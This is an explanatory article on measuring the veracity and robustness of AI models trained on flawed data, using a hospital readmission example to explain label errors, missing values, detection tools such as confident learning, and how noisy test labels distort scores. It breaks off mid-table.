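# Testing AI systems trained on poor-quality data: how to measure whether their outputs are true and whether they hold up

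## What veracity, robustness and poor data mean

Developers build most AI systems now in use by collecting past examples and adjusting a model until its outputs fit them. If the examples are wrong, incomplete or out of date, the model can learn their faults, and an ordinary test may not reveal this. Veracity is the degree to which outputs, or the data behind them, agree with the facts. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when training data, inputs or conditions get worse or change.

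Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. It has 10,000 records of past stays. Each record contains 20 features, the inputs to the model, such as age, diagnosis, length of stay and blood results. Each also has a label, the answer the model should give: "readmitted" or "not readmitted". During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A model can do well at this by memorising the records, so the hospital keeps another 1,000 records from the same archive out of training as a test set. It then compares the trained model's predictions on the test set with the labels and uses the result to estimate how well the model will do on new patients.

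*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* points out that hospitals produce those records for treatment and insurance claims. AI developers later reuse them to build prediction models. A billing clerk has no reason to care whether a patient went to another hospital three weeks later, but that is the outcome the model has to predict.

### Veracity, and how to count it

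Writers on data have never agreed on what veracity means. *Extracting Value from Grey Literature* (2026) repeats a 2015 survey's definition of veracity as conformity with truth or fact, which deception, duplication, incompleteness and delay all put in doubt. In *Veracity Roadmap*, Lukoianova and Rubin divide veracity into objectivity, truthfulness and credibility. *Towards Quantifying Requirements Technical Debt for Software Requirements concerning Veracity* (2024) cites researchers who found no agreed definition, and others, working on a New Zealand government project, who extend the word to cover trust, authenticity and demonstrability. The narrow sense, agreement with the facts, is the one a test can measure.

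Veracity can describe both data and a model's outputs. The veracity of a hospital's data is the degree to which its records match what happened to its patients. The veracity of its model's outputs is the degree to which the predictions match what happens to new patients. A model can predict well even if some of its training labels are false, as long as the true ones outweigh them, and a model trained on flawless records can still be wrong about an individual patient.

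To measure the outputs, the hospital counts. Suppose the test set of 1,000 gives these results:

| | Label: readmitted | Label: not readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts readmission | 60 | 60 |
| Model predicts no readmission | 40 | 840 |

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the label, is (60 + 840) / 1,000, or 90%. Precision, the share of predicted readmissions that match the label, is 60 / 120, or 50%. Recall, the share of labelled readmissions that the model predicted, is 60 / 100, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.55 here and approaches zero if either precision or recall does.

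The hospital model's 90% accuracy is no better than that of a model that predicts "not readmitted" for everybody, which finds none of the patients who are readmitted. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) preferred F1 to accuracy because a model can score high accuracy on imbalanced data by always guessing the common label. They computed F1 for each label separately and averaged the scores. On that measure, the hospital's model gets 0.74 and the one that always predicts "not readmitted" gets 0.47. Which figure matters most depends on what the hospital does with a prediction. If a nurse visits every patient the model flags, low precision means many visits go to patients who would not have been readmitted, and low recall means many who would be readmitted get no visit.

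All four measures compare predictions with labels, not with facts. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". Most of the difficulty in testing a system trained on poor data arises because the accepted values can differ from the true ones. The gap can be even wider for language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that such a model can get better at producing what sounds correct, judging by its training text, with no grounding in whether the content is true.

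### Robustness

NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a model's ability to keep predicting reliably under *specified* changes to its inputs, whether caused by an attacker or by something ordinary like a noisy sensor. No model withstands every change, so a claim of robustness means little until someone lists the changes and says how much loss of performance is tolerable. For systems trained on poor data, the list has to include faults in the training records as well as in the inputs.

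A model can have either robustness or veracity without the other. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) calls robustness "orthogonal to performance". A model that does very badly on its training data and equally badly on its test data still counts as robust, because its performance did not change. The hospital's empty model is the extreme case, completely stable but useless. It would still predict "not readmitted" if half the inputs were blanked out and every patient's age were doubled.

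The opposite failure is a model that is right on average but fragile. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, recount an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Another team built a new test set closely related to the original, and classifiers that had done well on the original were notably less accurate on the new one. The hospital could have the same problem with a ward code. If heart-failure patients, who often come back, have always stayed on ward 7B, the model may learn to rely on "7B" and predict well until the hospital moves those patients to another floor. A feature like this is a shortcut, which *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes as a signal in the training data that will be missing in use or will relate to the outcome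 quite differently.

NIST also warns that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Dropping the ward code would probably lower the model's score on the old test set by a few points and prevent a much larger drop after the move.

### The dimensions of data quality

"Poor data" covers many faults, which call for different checks. Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris (2025), in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice*, describe data quality as the degree to which data meet specific requirements and are fit for use. Researchers divide it into dimensions, each an aspect in which data can be good or bad, but the terms are not used consistently. Papastergios and colleagues examined seven open-source checking tools and found "completeness" used both for counting the rows of a table and for looking for empty cells. They also note that writers sometimes use "timeliness", "freshness"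 and "currentness" interchangeably. Budach and colleagues give exact definitions for the first six dimensions below. The last three appear in Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, a review of 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial sensors and similar equipment.

| Dimension | Meaning | A fault in the hospital's records |
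|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Values are present | The kidney test is blank for half the patients |
| Feature accuracy | Input values match the facts | A clerk typed an age of 17 for a patient of 71 |
| Label accuracy | Labels match the facts | A patient who came back on day 12 has the label "not readmitted" |
| Consistency | Each thing has one name | "Heart failure", "HF" and "CHF" all appear as diagnoses |
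| Uniqueness | No record appears twice | A transfer between wards created a second copy of the same stay |
| Class balance | Each label has a similar number of examples | Only about one stay in ten has the label "readmitted" |
| Timeliness | Records are recent enough for the task | The records end before the hospital began home visits |
| Representativeness | The data cover the cases the model will meet | All the records come from the main site, but a rural clinic will use the model too |
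| Provenance | The origin and history of the data are known | 2,000 records came from a clinic that has since closed, and nobody knows who labelled them |

Some of these faults are visible in the file itself. Budach and colleagues define completeness as one minus the average share of missing values per feature, excluding the label, which a short script can compute. If half the kidney test values are missing and the other 19 features have no gaps, the completeness of the hospital's data is 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975. The score is high even though the kidney test column is nearly worthless. A script can just as easily count exact duplicates and measure class balance.

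Label accuracy is harder to measure. It is one minus the share of wrong labels, but to calculate it the hospital must already know which labels are wrong, and the file does not contain that information. The same problem applies to feature accuracy, except where a value is obviously impossible. Timeliness and representativeness depend on facts about the present hospital and its patients. Research effort does not seem to match the difficulty of measurement, at least in the field that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed, where 14 of their 27 studies dealt with inaccurate or noisy values and three with the quality of labels.

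Whether a fault in the data matters depends on what the data is used for. An archive that ends before the home visits began is fine for writing a history of the hospital but may be bad for predicting next month's readmissions.

### Random error, patterned error and tampering

The number of wrong labels says less than one might expect about the harm they do. It matters more how they fall.

Suppose first that clerks mislabel records at random, so that every label has a 5% chance of being wrong. A group of patients whose true readmission rate is 10% will have a recorded rate of about 14%, and a group whose true rate is 30% will have a recorded rate of about 32%. Both recorded rates are too high, but the riskier group still looks riskier, and a model trained on enough of these records can still rank patients by risk roughly correctly.

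Now suppose the clerks make no mistakes, but 1,000 of the 10,000 patients live across a river, closer to another hospital. A hundred of them relapse within the month. Forty return to the first hospital and sixty go to the nearer one, which does not report back, so the archive lists those sixty as "not readmitted". Only 0.6% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than the tired clerks produced, but the recorded readmission rate for patients across the river is 4% when the true rate is 10%. A model trained on this archive will associate living across the river with a lower risk of relapse.

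Collecting more records does not help. *Big Spectrum Data* (2014), on radio-frequency measurements, makes the general point that sampling error usually shrinks as a data set grows, while bias does not. *Statistical Inference, Learning and Models in Big Data* (2015) says that sampling bias misleads as easily in large data sets as in small ones. With 100,000 records, the hospital would still see 4% and would have more confidence in that figure.

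Tampering, called data poisoning when it targets training data, is deliberate, unlike the other two kinds of error. A contractor paid according to readmission rates might change labels, or an outsider might slip false records into a shared database. A capable attacker can make the changes look like either of the other two kinds. But someone has to access the data and alter it, which a log or an unexplained source may reveal.

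Patterned error is the hardest to see because there is no such event. Random mistakes tend to give nearly identical patients different labels, which a checker can look for. The sixty false labels agree with one another, and rereading the hospital's own files will confirm every one of them, since those files contain nothing about the other hospital. The labels also have a fully documented origin, but Gopinath and colleagues stress that this does not prove that the recorded values are correct.

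### Where the bad data sit

Faults can enter the data before or after training, so Budach and colleagues ran experiments in which they damaged only the training data, only the test data, or both.

The training data can be bad even though the inputs in use are clean. This happens if the hospital typed its archive from old paper files but has since installed a system that records new patients correctly. The model may then have learned errors that no longer occur. The reverse happens if a research team corrects all 10,000 records by hand, but the night shift that uses the finished model leaves half the fields blank. Both are bad when the same careless process produces the archive and the new inputs.

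For missing values, that last combination was often not the worst. Budach and colleagues found that models generally performed better on data with gaps if their training data had gaps too, presumably because training had already fitted them to the placeholder that stands for a missing value. Cleaning only the training data can therefore make a model perform worse when the inputs it gets in use still have gaps.

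Labels need to be considered separately from the rest of the data, because a new patient arrives without one. A wrong label in the test set distorts the model's measured performance, though it doesn't directly harm a patient. If a hospital trains a model on a carefully labelled archive but tests it on carelessly labelled data, it may discard a model that is better than its score suggests.

### The test set comes from the same archive

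Careless errors in test labels tend to make a model look worse than it is. It is more dangerous, and more usual, for test and training records to come from the same source and so share its errors. The hospital took its 1,000 test records from the same archive as its 10,000 training records. About 100 of the test patients live across the river. Ten of them relapsed, and six of those ten went to the other hospital, so they are falsely labelled "not readmitted". A model that repeats this error for all six is scored as correct six times, while a model that correctly predicts their readmission is charged with six errors. The more truthful model therefore gets the lower score, and the hospital could not detect this from the table of counts.

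Budach and colleagues produced an extreme version of this by replacing a growing share of the labels in both the training and test data with wrong ones. F1 fell at first, but for every classification algorithm and data set they used, it began to rise again once the share of wrong labels passed one divided by the number of classes (half, where there are two). With two classes, this happens because a model trained on mostly reversed labels learns the reversed answers, which match most of the labels in the test set, so its score rises as its outputs get further from the truth.

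Gopinath and colleagues see the same risk after a system goes into use. A fault that enters before training can become part of the baseline that engineers later use to judge new data, so a monitor that relies on this baseline may miss the fault or detect only a later symptom. They propose this pattern by combining several studies, and no single study has traced it from end to end. They say safeguards such as trusted reference data and independent evidence of where the data came from can interrupt it.

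For the hospital, that means going outside its own archive. It could phone a sample of discharged patients or match their names against the other hospital's admissions. Labels checked this carefully can serve as reference labels, the standard of truth in a test, but they are too expensive for the hospital ever to have 11,000 of them.

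## Checking the training data for errors

The hospital can check much of its archive without contacting patients. It should start with the cheap checks, because their results show where the expensive ones are worth the money. A sensible order is to trace where the records came from, check them against rules, work out why values are missing, estimate how many labels are wrong, look for the individual errors, and write down what nobody could check.

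### Where the records came from

Tracing provenance means finding out who entered the values in each column, when and why, and what software changed them afterwards. The label column deserves the most attention. Suppose a script created it by searching for a second admission to the same hospital within 30 days and writing "not readmitted" if it found none. The script would mislabel patients who were readmitted to a different hospital in that time. Spending an hour reading the script is the hospital's best chance of discovering this error.

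Teams often skip checking their training data for errors. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, note that documentation and records of where data came from often get low priority during data collection. EU data protection law requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", but Wang and colleagues point out that it is far from obvious how to measure this.

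### Rules that records must satisfy

The next step is to look for values that cannot be right. Papastergios and colleagues found 25 kinds of check in the seven tools they examined. Most are simple, such as checking that a value falls within a range, a date is recent enough, a column has the right data type, or an identifier appears only once. Only one of the seven tools has a ready-made check that compares two values in the same row, though four let users write such a rule as a database query. Only one has a built-in check for conflicting labels.

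The hospital most needs the rarer checks, which compare values with each other. The discharge date must not be earlier than the admission date, and the length of stay must equal the difference between the two. A patient of 17 should not be on the geriatric ward. If a record is labelled "not readmitted" but the same patient number appears again 12 days later, either the label or the second record is wrong, and the hospital has found an error with little effort.

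A broken rule proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which value to change. Data can also pass every rule and still contain errors. An age of 71 typed as 17 may break a rule, but 71 typed as 77 won't. Rules also miss placeholders entered for missing values. *From Data Imputation to Data Cleaning* (Jäger and Bießmann, 2024) gives the example of "999999" in a phone number field, which a count of empty cells would treat as a real value.

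### Why values are missing

Half of the hospital's patients have no kidney test result. How much this matters depends on why, and statisticians distinguish three possibilities.

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory computer lost every second result, for example.
- **Missing at random.** The chance of a gap depends only on values that the file does contain. If doctors order the test more often for older patients and consider nothing else, tested and untested patients of the same age have equally healthy kidneys on average. (The name is unfortunate, since these gaps aren't random in the ordinary sense.)
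- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among patients who are alike in every recorded respect. This happens if doctors skip the test when a patient shows no sign of kidney trouble and don't write down what they saw.

If patients with a result are 74 years old on average and those without one are 58, the hospital has clear evidence that the gaps are not completely random.

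The hospital cannot use the same check to tell the second case from the third. Suppose age alone explains the gaps, and the hospital estimates from tested patients of the same age that 12% of the untested patients have abnormal kidneys. Now suppose instead that doctors also skipped patients who looked well, and the true figure is 4%. Both cases produce the same file, with the same 5,000 results, 5,000 blanks and ages, so any calculation on the file gives the same answer in both. The hospital needs outside information to tell them apart, such as the doctors' reasons for ordering tests or results that family doctors hold.

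The choice matters when someone fills in the missing values, a step statisticians call imputation. A common method, as Jäger and Bießmann describe it, trains a separate model for each column to predict a value from the others in the same row. This would fill in about 600 abnormal results in either story, which is correct in the first but too many in the second, where only 200 exist. If the hospital can't find out which story is true, it can train its readmission model under both assumptions and see whether the predictions change much.

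### How many labels are wrong

To estimate label errors, the hospital draws 400 of the 10,000 records at random and has staff recheck each label by hand. They find 32 wrong labels, or 8%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the usual formula for a 95% interval shows by how much:

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 0.08 ± 0.027

The interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.7%, or between 530 and 1,070 wrong labels in the whole archive. Halving the interval's width would require checking four times as many records.

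The 8% error rate is an average across both labels, and their individual rates can differ widely. Suppose 40 of the 400 records are labeled "readmitted" and 12 of those labels are wrong, while 20 of the 360 "not readmitted" labels are wrong. Then 30% of the "readmitted" labels are wrong, compared with under 6% of the "not readmitted" labels. The 30% is based on only 40 records, so its interval is wide, about 16% to 44%.

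A random sample can also easily miss a problem confined to a small group. About 40 of the 400 patients will live across the river, and only two or three of them will have one of the sixty false labels described earlier, too few to show a pattern. But the hospital has read the script, so it knows which groups to check. A separate sample of 200 patients from across the river should turn up about a dozen false labels, all of them "not readmitted". The hospital should also take a separate sample of the 2,000 records from the closed clinic.

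The estimate will be too low unless the staff have better evidence than the archive. The interval accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for mistakes the staff make when checking.

### Finding the individual errors

The sample suggests that around 800 labels are wrong, and the staff have found 32 of them. Software can help locate the others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang presented the best-known method in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a free program called cleanlab. It looks for records whose labels differ from what a model would predict from the rest of the data. Ten records are enough to show how it works.

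| Record | Label | Predicted probability of readmission | Likely label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Readmitted | 0.80 | Readmitted | Readmitted |
| B | Readmitted | 0.70 | Readmitted | Readmitted |
| C | Readmitted | 0.60 | Readmitted | Readmitted |
| D | Readmitted | 0.10 | Not readmitted | Readmitted |
| E | Not readmitted | 0.05 | Not readmitted | Readmitted |
| F | Not readmitted | 0.05 | Not readmitted | Not readmitted |
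| G | Not readmitted | 0.10 | Not readmitted | Not readmitted |
| H | Not readmitted | 0.15 | Not readmitted | Not readmitted |
| I | Not readmitted | 0.40 | Undecided | Not readmitted |
| J | Not readmitted | 0.75 | Readmitted | Readmitted |

First, the hospital needs a predicted probability for each record from a model that did not train on that record, because a model that did could have memorised a wrong label and would reproduce it. The hospital splits the archive into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, predicts the fourth, and repeats this until it has predicted every part.

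Second, the method sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label among the records that have it. For "readmitted" this is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 4, or 0.55. For "not readmitted" the six probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.25, which average 0.75. Separate thresholds help when one label is rare or when the model is overconfident about one label.

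Third, each record gets a likely label, the one whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches both, the more probable label wins. Record I reaches neither, so the method leaves it out of the count. The result is a table of given labels against likely ones:

| | Likely readmitted | Likely not readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Given label: readmitted | 3 | 1 |
| Given label: not readmitted | 1 | 4 |

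Scaling each row up so that it sums to the number of records with that label (four and six) gives an estimate of 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 wrong labels out of ten.

Finally, the method ranks the suspected errors. One way is to take the probability of the given label and subtract that of the most likely other label. D scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 and J scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, so D ranks first.

But D's label is correct. He was a fit young man who seemed unlikely to return after his short stay, but he came back after a fall. J's label is a clerk's mistake, which the method correctly flagged. E's label is also wrong, and the method missed it. She is one of the patients across the river, and she went to the other hospital when she relapsed. The model had learned from her neighbours' false labels that such patients do not return, so it gave her wrong label a probability of 0.95. The method's estimate of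 2.2 errors was close to the true count of two only because the false alarm on D offset the missed error on E.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but all leopards are equally likely to be mislabeled. E's case violates this assumption because the risk of a wrong label at the hospital depends on where the patient lives.

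The problem in D's case is worse for forecasts than for pictures, because a picture determines its correct label, while two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Readmission is rare, so in the full archive the threshold for "readmitted" might be only 0.30. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.35 and the label "not readmitted" would then be flagged as a possible error. But even if the model's probabilities are perfect, about two-thirds of patients with that risk really did stay at home.

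### How well the detectors do

Precision and recall can also score a detector of label errors. Precision is the share of the labels it flags that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. Northcutt and colleagues tested their main method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after switching 20% of the labels. Its precision was 67% to 70% and its recall was 86% to 88%. They also had people check 500 of the flagged labels from ImageNet, who found a problem with the label or with the categories themselves in 58% of cases. On Amazon reviews, the method wrongly flagged sarcastic ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method picked out on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

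Precision tends to fall when errors are rare, because there are more correct labels to flag by mistake. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) ran cleanlab on a 100-class version of ImageNet. With 40% of labels wrong, precision was 73% and recall 85%. With 5% wrong, recall was still 83%, but precision was only 25%. If the hospital had 500 wrong labels and got the same results, it would have to check about 1,640 records to find 417 errors. That is far fewer than all 10,000, but it would be reckless to change all 1,640 labels automatically, because most of them would be correct. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, precision was at least 95% at every error rate, so the difficulty of the task also matters.

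The pattern of the errors also matters. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared confident learning with their own method, the label-swap audit, in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. For each training example, the audit finds which of a neural network's internal numbers the example would change most if training continued. It then compares that pattern with the average for each class and flags the example if a different label would fit better. The recall figures here are calculated from the paper's reported precision and number of flags.

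| Data | Wrong labels | Confident learning: precision / recall | Label-swap audit: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 96% / 97% | 99% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, errors between similar classes | 20% | 77% / 67% | 96% / 85% |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators' errors | 39% | 93% / 81% | 97% / 71% |
| CIFAR-100, errors between similar classes | 40% | 56% / 67% | 95% / 64% |
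| CIFAR-100, human annotators' errors | 41% | 84% / 70% | 96% / 45% |
| Food photographs with labels from web searches | 19% | 46% / 48% | 74% / 50% |

The first two rows have the same share of wrong labels, but confident learning missed 3% of the random errors and a third of the patterned ones. It missed that many even though the patterned errors satisfied its assumption that the risk of a wrong label depends only on the class. The hospital's river errors don't satisfy that assumption, so the hospital should expect worse results. The label-swap results don't show that the newer method would solve this problem. Li, Fan and colleagues tested it only on pictures and text, not on tables of patient data, and on text it found few of the errors once the network had learned them.

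Their results show that training can make label errors hard to find. After 40 passes through the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the network reproduced 99% of the wrong ones, so comparing its predictions with the labels found almost no errors. But after two passes, ranking examples by how badly the model fitted them separated wrong labels from right ones almost perfectly.

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared ways of detecting wrong labels in image and tabular data. Holding records out of training consistently helped only with confident learning. The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities throughout training, including the early stages before it had memorised the errors, but no method was best in every case. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark on tabular data alone that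 also found no method was always best. In that benchmark, wrong labels often lay near the boundary between classes, where detectors are also most likely to flag correct labels as wrong.

Pickler and colleagues had each detector flag exactly as many labels as were wrong. A real hospital doesn't know that number, but it can estimate it from the sample of 400. It can start by phoning the 800 patients whose labels look most suspicious and stop when the calls no longer turn up many errors.

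### When cleaning helps and when it does harm

*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether repairing data improves a model, using 14 data sets and seven kinds of model and repeating each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. For missing values, it compared deleting the incomplete records with filling the gaps. For other faults, it compared automatic repair with leaving the data alone.

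| Fault | Better results | No clear difference | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Removing duplicates made results worse twice as often as it improved them, largely because the software deleted records that were not duplicates. The more aggressive of the two duplicate detectors made results worse in 34% of experiments, and the simpler one in 11%. A program may flag two elderly patients with the same diagnosis, ward and length of stay as duplicates, and deleting one record loses real information.

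The figure for wrong labels overstates the benefit of cleaning because it combines experiments that changed the training labels with experiments that changed the test labels. Cleaning the training labels improved the model in 19% of cases and made it worse in 22%. Most of the apparent benefit came from cleaning the test labels, which changes the score without changing the model. Only one data set, on clothing, had naturally occurring wrong labels. On that data set, cleanlab made results worse in 9 of 14 experiments, and correction by people worked better than the best automatic method.

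*CleanML* had no fully correct version of each data set to compare with, a serious limitation that *REIN* (2023) points out. It therefore could not show how close a repaired model came to one trained on correct data. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their models against clean labels for most of their picture sets, and their results are much more favourable. Removing the examples that their audit flagged and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 experiments, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. This comparison matters because even a useless detector can pick a good subset by chance, as *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns.

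The two sets of results are compatible. The largest gains, of 28 to 47 points, came when 60% of the labels were wrong. In most of the *CleanML* label experiments, the researchers had switched at most 5% of the labels, so there was less to gain and each mistaken correction did relatively more harm. The hospital's 8% is much closer to 5% than to 60%.

Automatic repair of inputs needs similar care. Jäger and Bießmann built a program that uses the rest of the row to predict a plausible range for each value and replaces values outside it. The repairs improved predictions in most of their 320 experiments, but they trained the program on clean data, which the hospital doesn't have. If the program were trained on the archive, it could learn to treat the archive's mistakes as normal.

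The safest way for the hospital to use a detector is to phone the patients whose records it flags. If the hospital deleted the flagged records instead, it would remove patients like D, who show that fit young people sometimes come back, and keep patients like E. The remaining data would be more consistent but less accurate. The hospital should keep the original values of anything it repairs, and use the same reference labels to compare models trained on the data before and after the repairs.

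### Recording what nobody could check

The hospital should list the questions that remain open, along with the records they affect and the evidence that would settle them. Nobody knows who labelled the closed clinic's 2,000 records, but phoning a sample of its patients would help the hospital estimate how many labels are wrong. The hospital may not know why kidney tests are missing until someone asks the doctors. If the other hospital refuses to share its admissions, "not readmitted" will mean only "not readmitted here" for patients who live across the river. If the auditors report that those labels passed every check, whoever builds the test set next will assume they are correct.

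## Building a test set when the labels cannot be trusted

If about 8% of the archive's labels are wrong, then about 8% of the hospital's 1,000 test labels are probably wrong too. The model's true accuracy may be higher or lower than its score, depending on whether it repeats the archive's labeling errors.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a model gives the true answer for 95% of patients, and careless clerks have flipped 8% of the test labels at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, since with only two possible answers, two wrong ones must be the same. If the clerks' errors have nothing to do with the model's, then

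observed accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h

where a is the true accuracy and h is the share of wrong labels. Here that is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08, or 87.8%. The model loses 7.6 points on patients it got right, gets 0.4 back on patients it got wrong, and looks about seven points worse than it is.

A hospital that knows h can turn the formula round:

a = (observed accuracy − h) / (1 − 2h)

This gives (0.878 − 0.08) / 0.84, which is 95% again. But the hospital can only estimate that h is between 5.3% and 10.7%, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The formula breaks down as h approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information.

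The correction also assumes that labels are equally likely to be wrong where the model is right and where it is wrong. This is often untrue. The model that predicts "not readmitted" for every patient agrees with 90% of the labels, and the formula raises its estimated accuracy to 97.6%. But when staff rechecked 400 records, they found 12 false "readmitted" labels and 20 false "not readmitted" ones, so 48 of the 400 patients had actually been readmitted and the model is right for only 88%. The correction raised the estimate when it should have lowered it, because the label errors were concentrated among readmitted patients (20 of 48, against 12 of the other 352), whom this model always gets wrong.

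Wrong test labels are more misleading when the model has learned the same errors. Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong in a pattern that runs through both the training and test records, and a model trained on them repeats every one of these errors. If the model agrees with 95% of the test labels, 8 of those 95 points come from repeating false labels, so it is right about only 87% of patients. A second model that is right about 95% of patients, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors, would score 87.8% on the same test and rank below the first.

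For any two-class test, let x be the share of cases where the model repeats a wrong label. Those cases count as successes but are failures. The remaining wrong labels, h − x, count as failures but are successes. So

true accuracy = observed accuracy + h − 2x

With 95% agreement and 8% wrong labels, x can be anywhere from 3% to 8%, so the true accuracy can be anywhere from 87% to 97%. The hospital cannot narrow that range without finding out which labels are wrong.

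Cleaning the test labels with software may not help. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) shows that estimates of a model's error rates are wrong to the extent that the cleaning program's mistakes correlate with the model's scores. The hospital would risk that correlation if it used confident learning, the detector described earlier, with a model similar to the one it is testing. Estimates of recall suffer most when the positive class is rare. If the cleaning program finds the right number of readmissions but picks some of the wrong patients, the error in recall equals the error in the false-positive rate (the share of patients who stayed home that the model flags) multiplied by the ratio of negative to positive cases. With 88% of patients staying home and 12% coming back, the error in recall is about seven times as large.

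### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct remedy is to find out whether each patient in a random sample was readmitted, and score the model on those patients alone. Phoning 400 patients at ten minutes each would take the hospital about 67 hours and measure the model's accuracy to within about three points. Recall would be much less certain, because only about 48 of the 400 will have been readmitted, so an estimated recall of 60% could be off by 14 points in either direction. The hospital can do better by phoning a larger share of the groups where readmissions are common or labels are doubtful, then weighting each group by its real share of discharges.

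Rechecking only the labels that the model disagrees with would take less work, but it can only raise the model's score. If the model has learned the archive's errors, the staff would review the 5% of cases where it disagrees with the labels and miss the 8% where the model and the label are both wrong.

The price of checking labels depends on who does it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared paid online workers with experts on the same set of ImageNet pictures with suspect labels. The workers spent 5 seconds on each label and the experts 67. Both groups found errors in the labels of about 42% of the pictures, so the workers were nearly as good as the experts at detecting wrong labels. They were worse at choosing the right replacement, because they more often accepted the alternative label on offer when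 experts judged that neither label fitted.

### Using several annotators

Even careful reviewers make mistakes. If three people label each case separately and each is wrong 8% of the time, the majority is wrong only 1.8% of the time (3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³), for three times the work. The lower error rate holds only if their mistakes are independent. Three nurses who read the same incomplete file will all wrongly conclude that a patient from across the river stayed home, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

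To see how consistent the labelling is, the hospital can measure agreement. Say two nurses label the same 100 patients. Both choose "readmitted" for 6 and "not readmitted" for 86, and they differ on the remaining 8, with each nurse choosing "readmitted" ten times in all. They agree on 92%, which sounds good, but two people who each picked ten patients at random would agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

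kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low kappa often means the instructions are vague. For example, one nurse may count a planned return for chemotherapy as a readmission while the other doesn't, which the hospital can settle with a written rule. A high kappa shows only that people gave the same answer, which may still be false.

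Some cases are hard to label even for people who take their time. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, at least two experts reviewed each ImageNet picture, looking up classes they did not know, and they agreed on 77% of the pictures. They settled the rest by discussion. The hospital could do the same, and should record which labels needed discussion, because a model output that differs from one of those labels is not necessarily wrong.

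### Finding out what happened from another source

The hospital can check a forecast against what later happened, which is better evidence than opinion. Matching its discharges against the other hospital's admissions or an insurer's claims would correct the false labels of patients readmitted across the river, without relying on anyone's memory or on who answers the phone. The matching requires legal permissions, takes time and gets some names wrong. The hospital also has to decide how to label patients who died at home, since they were never readmitted but hardly count as successes.

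The hospital could also run the model on today's discharges, withhold the predictions from ward staff, and collect the outcomes after 30 days. If staff saw the predictions, a nurse might visit a flagged patient and prevent the readmission, which would make the prediction look wrong. This method doesn't work for tasks like naming the object in a picture, where no later event shows which answer was correct.

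### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Phone calls give true labels but cost too much to make thousands of them. A language model could read thousands of family doctors' letters and guess who was readmitted, but some of its guesses would be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to combine the two. The method uses the cheap labels to get an estimate from many cases, measures on a small trusted sample how far off the cheap labels put it, and subtracts the difference:

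estimate = (average cheap score over N cases) − (average of cheap score minus trusted score over n cases)

Each of the readmission model's predictions gets a score of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the hospital has discharged 8,400 patients since it trained the model. Staff phone 400 of them, chosen at random, and the language model labels all 8,400.

| The readmission model's prediction matches | 8,000 patients not phoned | 400 patients phoned |
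|---|---|---|
| The language model's label | 92% | 91.5% |
| The outcome the patient reported | Unknown | 87.5% |

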